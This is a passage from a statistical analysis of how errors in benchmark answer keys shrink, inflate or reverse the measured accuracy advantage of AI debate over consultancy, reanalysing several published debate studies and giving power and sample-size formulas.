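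Khan and colleagues did not measure the key's error rate on the 47 questions, but the judges' verdicts limit how high it could be. Several judges saw each question under each protocol. When the debate verdicts on each question were pooled, with more weight given to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The pooled verdict differed from the key on only about one or two questions. It would have differed wherever an entry was reversed and most judges found the truth. So at most one or two entries are likely to be reversed, unless judges tended to make the same mistakes as the key.

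One reversed entry out of 47 would multiply the true gap by 0.96, and two would multiply it by 0.91. A measured gap of 10 points would then mean a true gap of 10.4 or 10.9 points. The researchers also read all 161 transcripts that led to a wrong verdict. Their list of causes includes weak quotations and inattentive judges but has no category for faulty questions, which Michael and colleagues needed.

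With so few questions, the errors in a particular key could happen to fall where consultancy did well. The experiments Khan and colleagues ran while refining their method, each on a fresh set of 16 or 32 questions, largely address this concern. Accuracy with finished debate transcripts ranged from 86% to 92% across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters, and debate scored higher than consultancy wherever they tested both. For chance errors in the key to explain that result, they would have to favor debate in every batch.

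AI judges showed a much larger difference, scoring 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for a factor of 0.91 would raise the 22-point gap to 24. An AI judge that could read the whole story matched the key 92.5% of the time, so random reversals can't affect more than about 7.5% of the entries. Even at that limit, the gap would be 26 points, and the conclusion would still be that these AI judges gained a lot from debate and almost nothing from consultancy.

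### COVID claims without an audited key

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on a subject about which judges already had opinions. Of the 68 judges, half had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half had sceptical ones. Each judged whether claims about the disease were true or false, with help from GPT-4o acting as two debaters or one consultant. In 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy (p < 0.01).

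The 121 claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts labelled claims by comparing them with journal articles. Rahman and colleagues screened the claims with a language model and then by hand, looking for ones that could be verified from reliable sources and trying to exclude those whose truth depended heavily on the date. This procedure is reasonable, but it does not measure how many labels are wrong. A label can also match its article and still be false, if the article was wrong or later research overturned it.

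Because every claim is either true or false, the factor is exactly 1 − 2ε. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, correcting for the errors raises the measured gap from 10.1 points to 11.2. If 10% are wrong, the corrected gap is 12.6 points. These rates are assumptions, chosen because they resemble the error rates found in rechecks of other datasets.

The study's accuracy scores put only a loose upper limit on the error rate. Its best judges were language models that Rahman and colleagues had instructed to imitate the human participants, and they reached 78.5% with debate. Random errors therefore can't affect more than about 21.5% of the labels. If the error rate were that high, the true gap would be nearly 18 points, which seems unlikely, but the accuracy scores don't rule it out.

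An imbalance between the two groups of sessions probably matters more than the wrong labels. Judges recorded an answer before hearing from the AI, and they were right 63.2% of the time in the debate sessions but 61.4% in the consultancy sessions, so debate started 1.8 points ahead. Subtracting that head start leaves a gap of 8.3 points, and correcting for 5% wrong labels raises it to 9.2, so the two adjustments roughly cancel in this study.

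Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, and the smaller lead was not significant (p = 0.2). Random label errors would shrink both leads by the same factor, so they can't explain why one is about three times the other. Label errors could explain this only if they fell on claims where the two kinds of judge behave differently.

### Nine tasks with nine different keys

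Kenton and colleagues cover the widest range of keys. They tested AI judges on nine tasks with 128 questions each and found that debate beat consultancy on every task. They report accuracies mainly as charts, so the useful quantity is a multiplier for gaps read from those charts.

For most of the multiple-choice datasets, the researchers kept the marked answer and one random alternative, as assumed for MMLU and GPQA above. Measured gaps on MMLU therefore need multiplying by about 1.07 to 1.10. The error rate in their MMLU sample may be slightly below 6.5%, because they left out business ethics, a subject whose questions lack clear right answers. Gaps on GPQA might need no correction or might need multiplying by as much as 1.5. The QuALITY questions had passed almost the same filter as those in Khan and colleagues' human test, so a reasonable guess is that measured gaps there are more than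 0.9 times the true gaps.

Kenton and colleagues also ran a version of GPQA in which the debaters, but not the judge, could read an expert's explanation of the marked answer. If the marked answer is wrong, the explanation presumably supports the wrong answer and helps the debater on that side persuade the judge. The error then affects the verdict, so a single factor derived for random errors does not apply.

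In other tasks the key is either nearly perfect or hard to define. PrOntoQA consists of logic puzzles that a program generates from formal rules, so the right answer follows from how each puzzle is built. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, often in everyday language that people can read in more than one way. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates from each dataset that their strongest judge had got wrong. On PrOntoQA, the judge made logical errors in 11 of the 12, and poor debating caused the other failure. On TruthfulQA, 6 of the 12 involved a naturally ambiguous question that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

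Ambiguity could cause half of the judge's failures and still hide only a modest part of debate's advantage. Suppose the judge fails on 10% of TruthfulQA questions, and half of those failures come from ambiguity. Then 5% of the questions are ambiguous ones that the judge failed. If the judge sides with the key on ambiguous questions about as often as against it, another 5% are ambiguous but were scored as correct. In total, 10% of the questions would be ambiguous, and the factor would be 0.90. This is only an illustration, since 12 transcripts can't support an estimate.

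Some tasks' keys have more errors than others, which complicates comparisons between tasks. Kenton and colleagues found that debate clearly beat unassisted judging when the judge couldn't see the source article, but gave little or no benefit when no information was hidden. GPQA and TruthfulQA are among the tasks without hidden information, so worse keys might explain some of this contrast, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Even if key errors multiplied the measured gap by 0.65, a true 10-point gap would still show up as 6.5 points.

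### Answers that a program can check

Experimenters can avoid many answer-key errors by choosing tasks whose answers a computer can verify. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and a puzzle solution must match the hidden grid exactly.

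In this design, a strong model, the proposer, writes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. Nobody is assigned one of two given options to defend, so the consultant isn't wrong half the time by design, and the gaps aren't directly comparable with the ten points found on QuALITY.

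The study measures performance by macro-F1. The F1 score for a category combines the share of answers the judge puts there that belong there with the share of answers belonging there that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly. On the programming problems, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for one pair of models, or 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. On the puzzles, the gain was 14.0 points for one pair and 15.7 for another. Two further pairs, both on programming problems, showed no significant change.

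For the puzzles, the factor should be very close to 1 if the published grids are right. It is less certain for programming, because weak tests can accept faulty programs and broken tests can reject correct ones. The experiment used CodeContests+, a version of an older dataset with new AI-written tests that accept more correct programs and fewer incorrect ones. Some errors presumably remain, and the study does not report their rate.

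Where the key's errors fall would matter, because most of debate's gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Their rate of false approvals fell by 7 to 10 points in the three pairs that benefited. That result depends on the tests being right when they reject a program. If a broken test rejects a sound program, a judge who approves it is charged with a false approval, while a judge who sides with a mistaken critic is scored as correct.

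Two of the study's three authors, Elasky and Nakasako, had earlier worked with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. They found that 171 tasks (15%) had broken tests and 208 (18%) had ambiguous specifications. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 18% and 33% of the tasks were flawed. Before repair, then, this mechanically checked key was worse than the QuALITY key that Michael and colleagues used, in which debaters doubted 13% of the answers.

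Repairing the tasks raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than we would expect from correcting simple random errors. If every broken test reversed the score and every ambiguous task amounted to a coin toss, with no overlap between the two groups, a judge whose true accuracy is 80% would lose about 14 points, and even a flawless judge would lose only 24. The repair probably also made judging easier, because clearer specifications help a judge tell whether a program does what it should. The change in raw accuracy after a repair can therefore overstate how much the errors in the old key had lowered the scores.

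### The correction beside the sampling error

The table lists the comparisons in which debate did better, with the standard error of each gap where the published figures allow a simple estimate. The standard errors for Khan and colleagues and for Rahman and colleagues understate the real uncertainty, because many verdicts share the same questions and judges.

| Comparison | Observed gap (standard error) | Sample | Key | Plausible factor | Implied gap |
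|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10 points (5.4) | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | QuALITY, rated by debaters | 0.84–0.94 | 11–12 points |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 10 points (at least 2.4) | 953 verdicts on 47 questions | QuALITY, stricter filter, no measured rate | 0.91–1 | 10–11 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10.1 points (at least 3.2) | 448 sessions per protocol, 121 claims | CheckCOVID, no measured rate | 0.80–0.90, assuming 5–10% errors | 11–13 points |
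| Kenton and colleagues, MMLU | Shown in charts | 128 questions | MMLU, re-annotated by Gema and colleagues | 0.91–0.94 | Observed × 1.07–1.10 |
| Kenton and colleagues, GPQA | Shown in charts | 128 questions | GPQA, no measured rate | 0.65–1 | Observed × 1–1.5 |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, programming | 7.3 and 14.0 points of macro-F1 | 976 problems | Automatic tests, no measured rate | Probably near 1 | About the same |
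| *Debate Helps Weak Judges*, puzzles | 14.0 and 15.7 points of macro-F1 | 120 problems | Exact match with a grid | About 1 | About the same |

For the human debates, the counts that best fit the published percentages and p-value are 130 correct out of 154 and 71 out of 96. These counts give a 95% interval for the observed gap of almost zero to 21 points. Dividing by 0.85 widens the interval to almost zero to 25 points and raises the central estimate from 10 to 12 points, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

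In a two-option study with random errors, the correction would equal one standard error if about 17% of the entries in Michael and colleagues' key were wrong, about 12% in Rahman and colleagues', and about 10% in Khan and colleagues'. This threshold falls as studies grow. With ten times as many independent sessions, Rahman and colleagues would have a standard error of about 1 point, and a key with 5% errors would be enough for the correction to match it.

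Small studies can also exaggerate the gap if only significant results are considered. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, a gap has to reach about 10 points to be significant. Suppose the true gap is 10 points and errors in the key shrink it to 8.5 on average. A study of this size would find a significant advantage for debate only about 37% of the time, and the observed gap in those cases would average about 14 points. Looking only at significant results therefore adds more than 5 points, while errors in the key remove 1.5. So 12 points is better read as a correction for one known bias than as the best estimate of how much debate helps. The later studies are less prone to this exaggeration because their samples are larger, and their observed gaps are also about 10 points.

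## When do key errors do something other than shrink the gap evenly?

Dividing a measured gap by 1 − 2ε recovers the true gap, on average, only if the errors in the key are random. If they are concentrated on the questions where one protocol beats the other, the measured gap shrinks much more than it would with the same number of random errors. Other patterns of error can enlarge the measured gap, reverse it, or create one between two equally accurate protocols.

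### Errors on the questions that separate the protocols

Suppose 20% of the questions are hard. On these, debate beats consultancy by 40 points, and 30% of the answers in the key are wrong. On the other 80%, debate leads by 2.5 points, and 2.5% of the answers in the key are wrong. The true gap overall is 10 points, and 8 of them come from the hard questions.

The errors are random within each group, so the factor 1 − 2ε applies to each group separately. The 8 points from the hard questions shrink to 3.2, the 2 points from the rest shrink to 1.9, and the measured gap is 5.1 points. Applying the average error rate of 8% to all the questions would give a measured gap of 8.4 points. An experimenter who knew only the average would divide 5.1 by 0.84 and report a gap of about 6 points.

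For the general formula, give each question its own error rate and its own gap between the protocols. Each question contributes its gap multiplied by one minus twice its error rate, and averaging over all the questions gives

Δ* = (1 − 2ε̄)Δ − 2Cov(ε, Δ).

Here ε̄ is the average error rate, and Cov(ε, Δ) is the covariance between the questions' error rates and their gaps. The covariance is positive when questions with higher error rates tend to have larger gaps. In the example it is 1.65 points, and twice that is the difference between 8.4 and 5.1.

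The formula can also be written as Δ* = Δ − 2ε̄D, where D is the true gap on the questions with wrong entries. In the example, three quarters of the wrong entries are on hard questions, so D is about 31 points and the errors shrink the gap by 2 × 0.08 × 31, or about 5 points. The gap shrinks by the simple factor only when D equals Δ, that is, when debate's lead is the same on the wrongly marked questions as it is overall.

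Errors can also be concentrated on questions where they do little to shrink the gap. Suppose the questions with a 30% error rate are so obscure that judges can only guess under either protocol, while debate leads by 12.5 points on the rest. The true gap is again 10 points and the average error rate is again 8%, but the measured gap is 9.5 points.

It is hard to predict which pattern a real key will follow. Questions that are hard for judges are often hard for whoever compiled the key, so errors are more likely on the questions where help matters. But debate helps only if the debaters can find and explain the answer, and on some hard questions they can't. One could use the debaters' ratings from the experiment by Michael and colleagues to compare debate's lead on the doubtful questions with its lead on the others.

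Uneven errors also remove the guarantee that the better protocol has the higher expected score, which Diochnos gives for errors with a single fixed rate. Experts may find some items harder to label than others, so a more realistic model is Massart noise, which lets the error rate vary from item to item as long as it stays below 50%. Suppose debate leads by 12 points on half the questions, where 30% of the key's entries are wrong, and trails by 8 points on the other half, where the key has no errors. Debate is actually 2 points better overall, but its expected score under this key is 1.6 points lower.

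Some experimental evidence comes from a related problem, choosing which examples people should label to train a classifier. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared picking the examples the classifier was least sure about with picking at random. With correct labels, picking uncertain examples was more accurate on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 points averaged over the labelling process. Uy then added label errors, either at random or mostly on hard examples. On a breast cancer dataset, errors on hard examples cut the advantage by about a point more than random errors did at six of the eight error rates tested. The other two datasets showed no clear extra loss. Uy put the errors in the training labels and kept the test labels clean, so this is only an analogy for errors in an answer key, but it suggests that errors on hard cases do extra damage in some datasets and not in others.

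### True claims and false claims

When judges rule on whether claims are true, the key may make more mistakes on one kind of claim. Let π be the share of claims that are really true. Let α be the share of true claims that the key marks false, and β the share of false claims that it marks true. If debate's lead is ΔT on true claims and ΔF on false ones, the true gap is πΔT + (1 − π)ΔF, and the measured gap is

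Δ* = π(1 − 2α)ΔT + (1 − π)(1 − 2β)ΔF.

If debate has the same lead on both kinds of claim, only the average error rate matters and the formula reduces to the simple factor. The trouble starts when a protocol helps with one kind and hurts with the other. In this example, the key mislabels 20% of the true claims and none of the false ones:

| | Share of claims | True gap | Key errors | Measured gap |
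|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 50% | +20 | 20% | +12 |
| False claims | 50% | −16 | 0% | −16 |
| All claims | 100% | +2 | 10% | −2 |

The better protocol appears worse, and adding more claims would only make experimenters more confident in the wrong answer. The simple factor would have predicted a measured gap of +1.6.

Ordinary protocols can produce this pattern. Any procedure that makes judges more willing to say "true" will raise their accuracy on true claims and lower it on false ones, even if they learn nothing from it. The net gap is then a small difference between two large effects, and a key error that shrinks only one of them can easily change the gap's sign.

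One-sided errors can also exaggerate a gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that most of debate's gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose debate makes judges of programming problems 10 points more accurate on faulty programs but 4 points less accurate on sound ones, because it makes them stricter. With equal numbers of each, the true gap is 3 points. If broken tests reject 20% of the sound programs, the measured loss on sound programs shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and the measured gap grows to 3.8. The direction of a test suite's errors therefore matters as well as their number.

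Ordinary two-option questions mostly avoid the problem. If the experimenters shuffle the options, there is no reason for errors in the key to be more common when the answer is A than when it is B.

### When the grader treats two systems differently

A fixed key lists the same answer whichever protocol the judge used, but an AI grader reads what each system wrote, so its error rates can differ between systems. If a grader accepts 95% of one system's right answers and 85% of another's, and accepts their wrong answers at the same rate, two systems that are both 75% accurate will appear 7.5 points apart.

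Key errors that are the same for both sides of a comparison can only shrink the gap evenly. According to *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, an epidemiological study that misclassifies people's exposure to a risk equally often whether or not they are ill should lose power but not produce more false positives. Unequal errors can produce more false positives.

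Fiedler found a severe case using MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two other models graded them. The graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, and had to decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points:

| Subject | True gap | Measured by Mistral Large | Measured by Gemma 4 31B |
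|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In biology, both graders turned Gemma's lead into a large deficit, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. This happened mainly because they accepted only about 75% of Gemma's right answers, compared with about 98% of Qwen's. The graders had instructions to reject insufficient reasoning, so perhaps Gemma often reached the right answer without writing out enough of its reasoning.

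The accurate figures in the table are not reassuring either. In law, Mistral Large measured the gap almost perfectly, but it scored the models at 72% and 70% when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. It overrated both by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled. Fiedler attributes this to luck, and the other grader ranked the two models in the wrong order on the same subject.

Fiedler's graders had a harder job than most, because they had neither the model's final answer nor a key to compare it with. When a judge picks A or B, a program can do the scoring, which avoids this problem. It could arise again in experiments with free-form answers, especially if the grader reads the transcript. Debate and consultancy transcripts look different, and a grader might well be more lenient towards one of them.

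### Systems that repeat the key's mistakes

Even a fixed key can favour one side if that side tends to make the same mistakes as the key. Cappelleri and Chambers state that in clinical trials, equal misclassification shrinks the measured effect of a treatment if it is independent of other errors. An answer key doesn't meet this condition when its errors coincide with the judge's.

The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets and had flagged items checked by five crowd workers each. They confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6%, in the 50,000-image validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Most of the errors were systematic confusions, such as labelling a tiger as a cheetah.

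Removing or correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 classifiers largely unchanged. But the ranking changed greatly on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a new label. On these images, NASNet, a large classifier, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller one, went from last to first. The larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes, which raised their measured accuracy.

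Mislabelled images with a clear correction made up 2.9% of the images Northcutt and colleagues used for this comparison. They calculated that if that share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would become more accurate than the larger ResNet-50 by the corrected labels, but the original labels would still put ResNet-50 ahead. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) summarises the study as finding that noisy benchmarks can lead people to choose worse models. That is fair for the noisier test sets that Northcutt and colleagues constructed, but not for ImageNet at its actual error rate.

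The reversal on the 1,428 images may also be partly due to how the researchers found them. The algorithm relied on the predictions of a ResNet-50, and the new label was always the one the algorithm had suggested. Classifiers that resemble ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on this subset, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to 2nd.

Language models can also learn a benchmark's mistakes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels by comparing how 114 models answered seven benchmarks. One leading reward model, which scores answers to help train other models, agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land considers this consistent with contamination, in which the benchmark's answers leak into the training data, or with too much tuning towards that benchmark.

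A judge like that would make debate look less useful than it is. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and an AI judge working alone repeats 78% of those errors. After a debate, good arguments reduce that to 38%. Debate has improved the judge's accuracy on those questions by 40 points, but scoring against the key turns the improvement into a loss and lowers debate's overall score by 2 points.

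This can happen without copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The correlation was substantial, and higher for more accurate models. If one model writes or checks the key and a similar model is the judge, the unassisted judge will probably get credit for some of the mistakes they share.

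### Judges who predict the key

Human judges can also try to choose the key's answer instead of the true one. When Irving and colleagues originally proposed AI debate in 2018, they told judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues thought this was too strict for human debaters, who sometimes misread the story, so they asked judges to pick the answer marked correct in the key.

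At least one judge took the instruction literally. A question about a story called "Muck Man" asked for the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with an altered body. One option was superhuman powers and the other was efficient labour and a shorter prison sentence. Before hearing any argument, the judge put 55% on the second option, partly because it seemed too clever for the question's author to have invented as a wrong answer. That was evidence about the answer key, unrelated to the story, and the key did mark the second option correct.

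This kind of reasoning can make the usual correction go in the wrong direction. Suppose debate makes judges 10 points better at predicting the marked answer, whether or not that answer is right, and 3% of the key's entries are reversed. The measured gap is then the full 10 points. But on the reversed questions, the debate judges are 10 points worse at finding the truth, so the true gap is 9.4. An experimenter who divided the measured gap by 0.94 would report 10.6, which is further from the true gap than the uncorrected 10.

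The same effect could be larger on disputable questions. If debate judges were 20 points better than consultancy judges at guessing what the writer had in mind on the 10% of questions that debaters called disputable, those questions alone would add 2 points to debate's lead. This is possible because debaters can argue about the writer's intentions as well as the story, as one did over "Rx".

The researchers' review of judges' mistakes offers a weak test of whether the key's errors were random. A judge loses a point to a reversed entry only after finding the true answer, which debate judges do more often. Debate judges also make fewer mistakes overall, so if the key's errors were random, bad questions should account for a larger share of the mistakes in debate than in consultancy. They did, with three debates and one consultancy tagged "bad question."

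The difference is in the direction that random errors predict, but four cases are too few to be conclusive. If bad questions caused the same share of mistakes under both protocols, at least three of the four cases would still fall in debates by chance about 29% of the time. The review also covered only verdicts marked wrong under the key. A judge who was misled into choosing an answer that the key wrongly listed as correct would have scored a point, so nobody would have reviewed the session. Random errors would produce only about one such verdict across all the human sessions, but judges who were good at predicting the key would produce more.

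### The largest possible distortion

With a fixed two-option key, the measured gap is always within 2ε̄ of the true gap, however the errors are distributed, provided that every question has one right answer and both protocols are tested on the same questions. The two gaps differ by 2ε̄D, where D is the true gap on the wrongly marked questions, and D can't exceed 100 points in either direction.

In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, debate led consultancy by 10.1 points. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20.1 points. But the lower end would require consultancy judges to have been right about every mislabelled claim and debate judges to have been wrong about every one. If the protocols' accuracy on the mislabelled claims differed by at most 40 points, the range would narrow to between 6.1 and 14.1. So label errors at this rate are very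 unlikely to have created debate's lead, although they could have changed it by several points in either direction.

The same limit does little to rule out key errors as the cause of a 2- or 3-point gap. A key with 2% errors could in principle create the whole gap, and a few mistakes shared by the key and one protocol's judges could account for a good part of it.

### One study has only one key

Random errors don't always shrink the gap in a particular study. In the earlier paired example, debate wins 20 questions and consultancy wins 10. If each entry in the key has a 10% chance of being wrong, the errors have about a 61% chance of shrinking the 10-point gap and a 17% chance of enlarging it. They have about a 21% chance of leaving it unchanged, which happens when they reverse equally many wins on each side or none.

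The measured gap also varies with which questions the experimenters happen to draw. Suppose the true accuracies are 80% and 70%, 10% of the key's entries are wrong at random, and each protocol gets its own set of questions. The measured gap averages 8 points, but it exceeds the true gap of 10 points in about 38% of studies with 100 questions per protocol, about 27% with 400, and about 8% with 2,000. With a perfect key, the measured gap would exceed 10 points about half the time at any sample size.

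Epidemiologists who studied diesel exhaust and lung cancer among workers argued that errors in estimating exposure had made their results too low in most scenarios. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust*, a critical review of that literature, objected that nobody can assume this for a given study. It cited simulations in which overestimates also occurred, more often when the true effect was small.

The same is true of protocols. If the true gap is only 2 points, a study with 100 questions per protocol and 10% random errors will measure a gap of more than 2 points about 48% of the time. The errors still shrink the gap on average, from 2 points to 1.6, but that 0.4-point difference is much smaller than the chance variation. A researcher who finds a small gap in a small study therefore can't argue that the true gap must be larger because the key had errors.

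## How many more questions does a noisy key require?

If the key contains random errors, experimenters need more questions to have the same chance of detecting a true gap. If debate is 80% accurate and consultancy 70%, an unpaired study needs about 291 questions per protocol with a perfect key, 512 if 10% of the entries are wrong, and 989 if 20% are. These figures assume two-option questions, a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. A paired design needs fewer questions, and key errors increase that number by a smaller factor.

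### The formula for separate sets of questions

When each protocol gets its own n questions, the usual formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

Here a and b are the two accuracies. The significance threshold determines z₁, which is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test, and the power determines z₂, which is 0.84 for 80% power. The sum in square brackets measures chance variation. A score that is either one or zero, with an average of a, has a variance of a(1 − a). Dividing the bracketed sum by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

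To be significant, an observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the expected gap were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss significance by chance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, only 20% would miss. So the expected gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives the formula.

For accuracies of 80% and 70%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37 and the squared gap is 0.01. Since (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, n is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, which rounds up to 291. Some calculators use a slightly different formula for the no-gap case and give 294.

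A noisy key changes only the scores that go into the calculation. With 10% errors in the key, the expected scores a and b become 0.74 and 0.66.

| Key error rate | Expected scores | Expected gap | Questions per protocol for 80% power | Power with 291 per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% and 70% | 10 points | 291 | 80% |
| 2% | 78.8% and 69.2% | 9.6 points | 324 | 76% |
| 5% | 77% and 68% | 9 points | 383 | 69% |
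| 10% | 74% and 66% | 8 points | 512 | 56% |
| 20% | 68% and 62% | 6 points | 989 | 33% |

Researchers who plan for 291 questions and unknowingly use a key in which 10% of the answers are wrong will miss a true 10-point gap 44% of the time instead of 20%. If 20% of the key's answers are wrong, they will miss it about two-thirds of the time.

### Why the cost grows faster than the gap shrinks

Key errors increase the required number of questions in two ways. First, they shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so this multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2ε)². For a 10% error rate that factor is 1.56, which raises 291 to 454. Second, key errors pull both accuracies towards 50%, where the variance of a one-or-zero score is largest. This raises the bracketed sum from 0.37 to 0.417, an increase of 13%, and adds the other 58 questions. The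 full multiplier is 1.56 × 1.13, or 1.76.

Substituting ε + (1 − 2ε)a for each accuracy and simplifying separates the two parts of the cost:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 2ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)²].

The last term in the bracket is the only one that involves the key, and it doesn't depend on the accuracies. For a true gap of 10 points, a 10% key error rate therefore adds about 221 questions per protocol wherever the gap lies. That is a modest addition when judges are barely better than guessing and a large one when they are nearly always right:

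| True accuracies | Perfect key | 10% key errors | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 389 | 610 | 1.6 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 | 512 | 1.8 |
| 95% and 85% | 138 | 359 | 2.6 |

Comparing good protocols normally takes fewer questions because their scores vary little from question to question, but a noisy key removes much of that advantage. This could matter more as judges improve. The number of extra questions is also inversely proportional to the square of the gap between protocols, so for a 5-point gap the same key adds about 883 questions per protocol.

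A noisy key requires fewer extra questions when there are more answer options, because a wrong verdict is then less likely to match a wrong key entry. With 10% key errors and accuracies of 80% and 70%, the requirement falls from 512 questions with two options to about 449 with four options and evenly spread errors, and to about 422 with free answers. With free answers, the multiplier can be smaller than the squared factor, because key errors pull scores towards zero instead of 50%, which reduces their variance if the judges are usually wrong.

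### Choosing numbers to put into the formula

The key's error rate is usually uncertain. In the earlier example, a check of 100 entries found 10 wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.5%. A rate of 5.5% requires 394 questions per protocol, while 17.5% requires 827. It seems sensible to plan for a rate near the top of the range. Similarly, in machine learning theory, Diochnos notes that algorithms for learning from noisy labels often need an upper bound on the error rate.

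Researchers who take their expected accuracies from an earlier study can easily correct for key errors twice. If that study used the same kind of key and found accuracies of 74% and 66%, those scores already reflect the errors, and putting them straight into the formula gives 512 questions. The adjustment is necessary only when the planned gap is a difference in true accuracy, such as the smallest improvement that would make debate worth adopting.

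Testing several tasks at once further raises the number of questions needed, since each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Kenton and colleagues used nine tasks in their experiments. A simple precaution for that many tasks is to divide the 5% threshold by nine, which raises z₁ from 1.96 to 2.77. The number of questions needed per protocol then rises from 291 to 484 with a perfect key, or from 512 to 851 with 10% errors.

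Ordinary AI benchmarks show the effect of such corrections. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that runs power calculations and significance tests on AI evaluations. As a demonstration, it compares every pair of nine models using their published MMLU scores, treating the 14,042 questions as a separate sample for each model. After adjusting for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Software of this kind computes power from whatever gap the user enters, so a user who starts with a true gap still has to shrink it by the attenuation factor first.

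### The same calculation in a hospital trial

Medical researchers meet this problem when they can't measure a trial's outcome perfectly. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, worked out the consequences for a trial with 2,512 patients. Clinicians for half the patients received an e-mail prompting them to hold a goals-of-care discussion, which covers the overall aims of a patient's treatment. The outcome was whether the patient's notes recorded such a discussion within 30 days.

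The researchers had originally aimed for 2,000 patients, without allowing for mistakes in measuring the outcome. They intended to let a language model find the discussions in the notes, but they were still developing it while the trial enrolled patients and didn't know how often it would err. When enrolment ended, they tested the model on 159 patients whose notes people had read in full. They then calculated the smallest difference the trial could detect with 80% power, assuming that 33.5% of the patients in the control group had a recorded discussion:

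| How the outcome is measured | Sensitivity | Specificity | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all the notes | 100% | 100% | 5.4 points |
| Model alone | 82.5% | 89.2% | 7.6 points |
| Model flags passages, people check them | 92.6% | 100% | 5.7 points |

They put the expected error-affected proportions into the standard power formula, the same method used for a noisy answer key. They also simulated 10,000 trials for each setting, and the simulated power closely matched the formula. Most of the loss comes from the shrinkage factor. For the model alone, Youden's J is 0.825 + 0.892 − 1 = 0.717, and dividing 5.4 points by 0.717 gives 7.5 points. To detect a 5.4-point difference with the model alone, the trial would have needed roughly 4,900 patients, almost twice as many as it had.

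The combined method lost so little power because people rejected the model's false alarms, leaving only missed discussions. A key for free-form answers has the same kind of one-sided error. Missed discussions also lowered the measured rates, moving them away from 50% and slightly reducing their variance, so the detectable difference was 5.7 points rather than 5.8 (5.4/0.926).

Lee, Kross and colleagues chose the combined method. Three people checked 7,494 short passages in about 34 hours, whereas reading the notes without the model would have taken an estimated 2,000 hours or more. But developing and testing the model had already taken over 500 hours of programming and 491 hours of reading notes. An experimenter with a doubtful answer key faces a similar choice between improving the measurement and enlarging the study.

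### Judging the same questions under both protocols

In a paired design, each question gives debate a win, consultancy a win, or neither. Score these as +1, −1 and 0. The average is the true gap, Δ. The squared score is 1 on every question where only one protocol is right, so its average is the disagreement rate, ψ, and the variance is ψ − Δ². If there were no true gap, the variance would simply be ψ. The required number of questions is

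n = (z₁√ψ + z₂√(ψ − Δ²))² / Δ².

The first square root is the standard deviation if there is no gap, which sets the threshold for significance. The second is the standard deviation if the gap is real, which determines how often a study reaches that threshold. The corresponding test is McNemar's, which compares the two protocols' numbers of wins and ignores questions where both are right or both are wrong.

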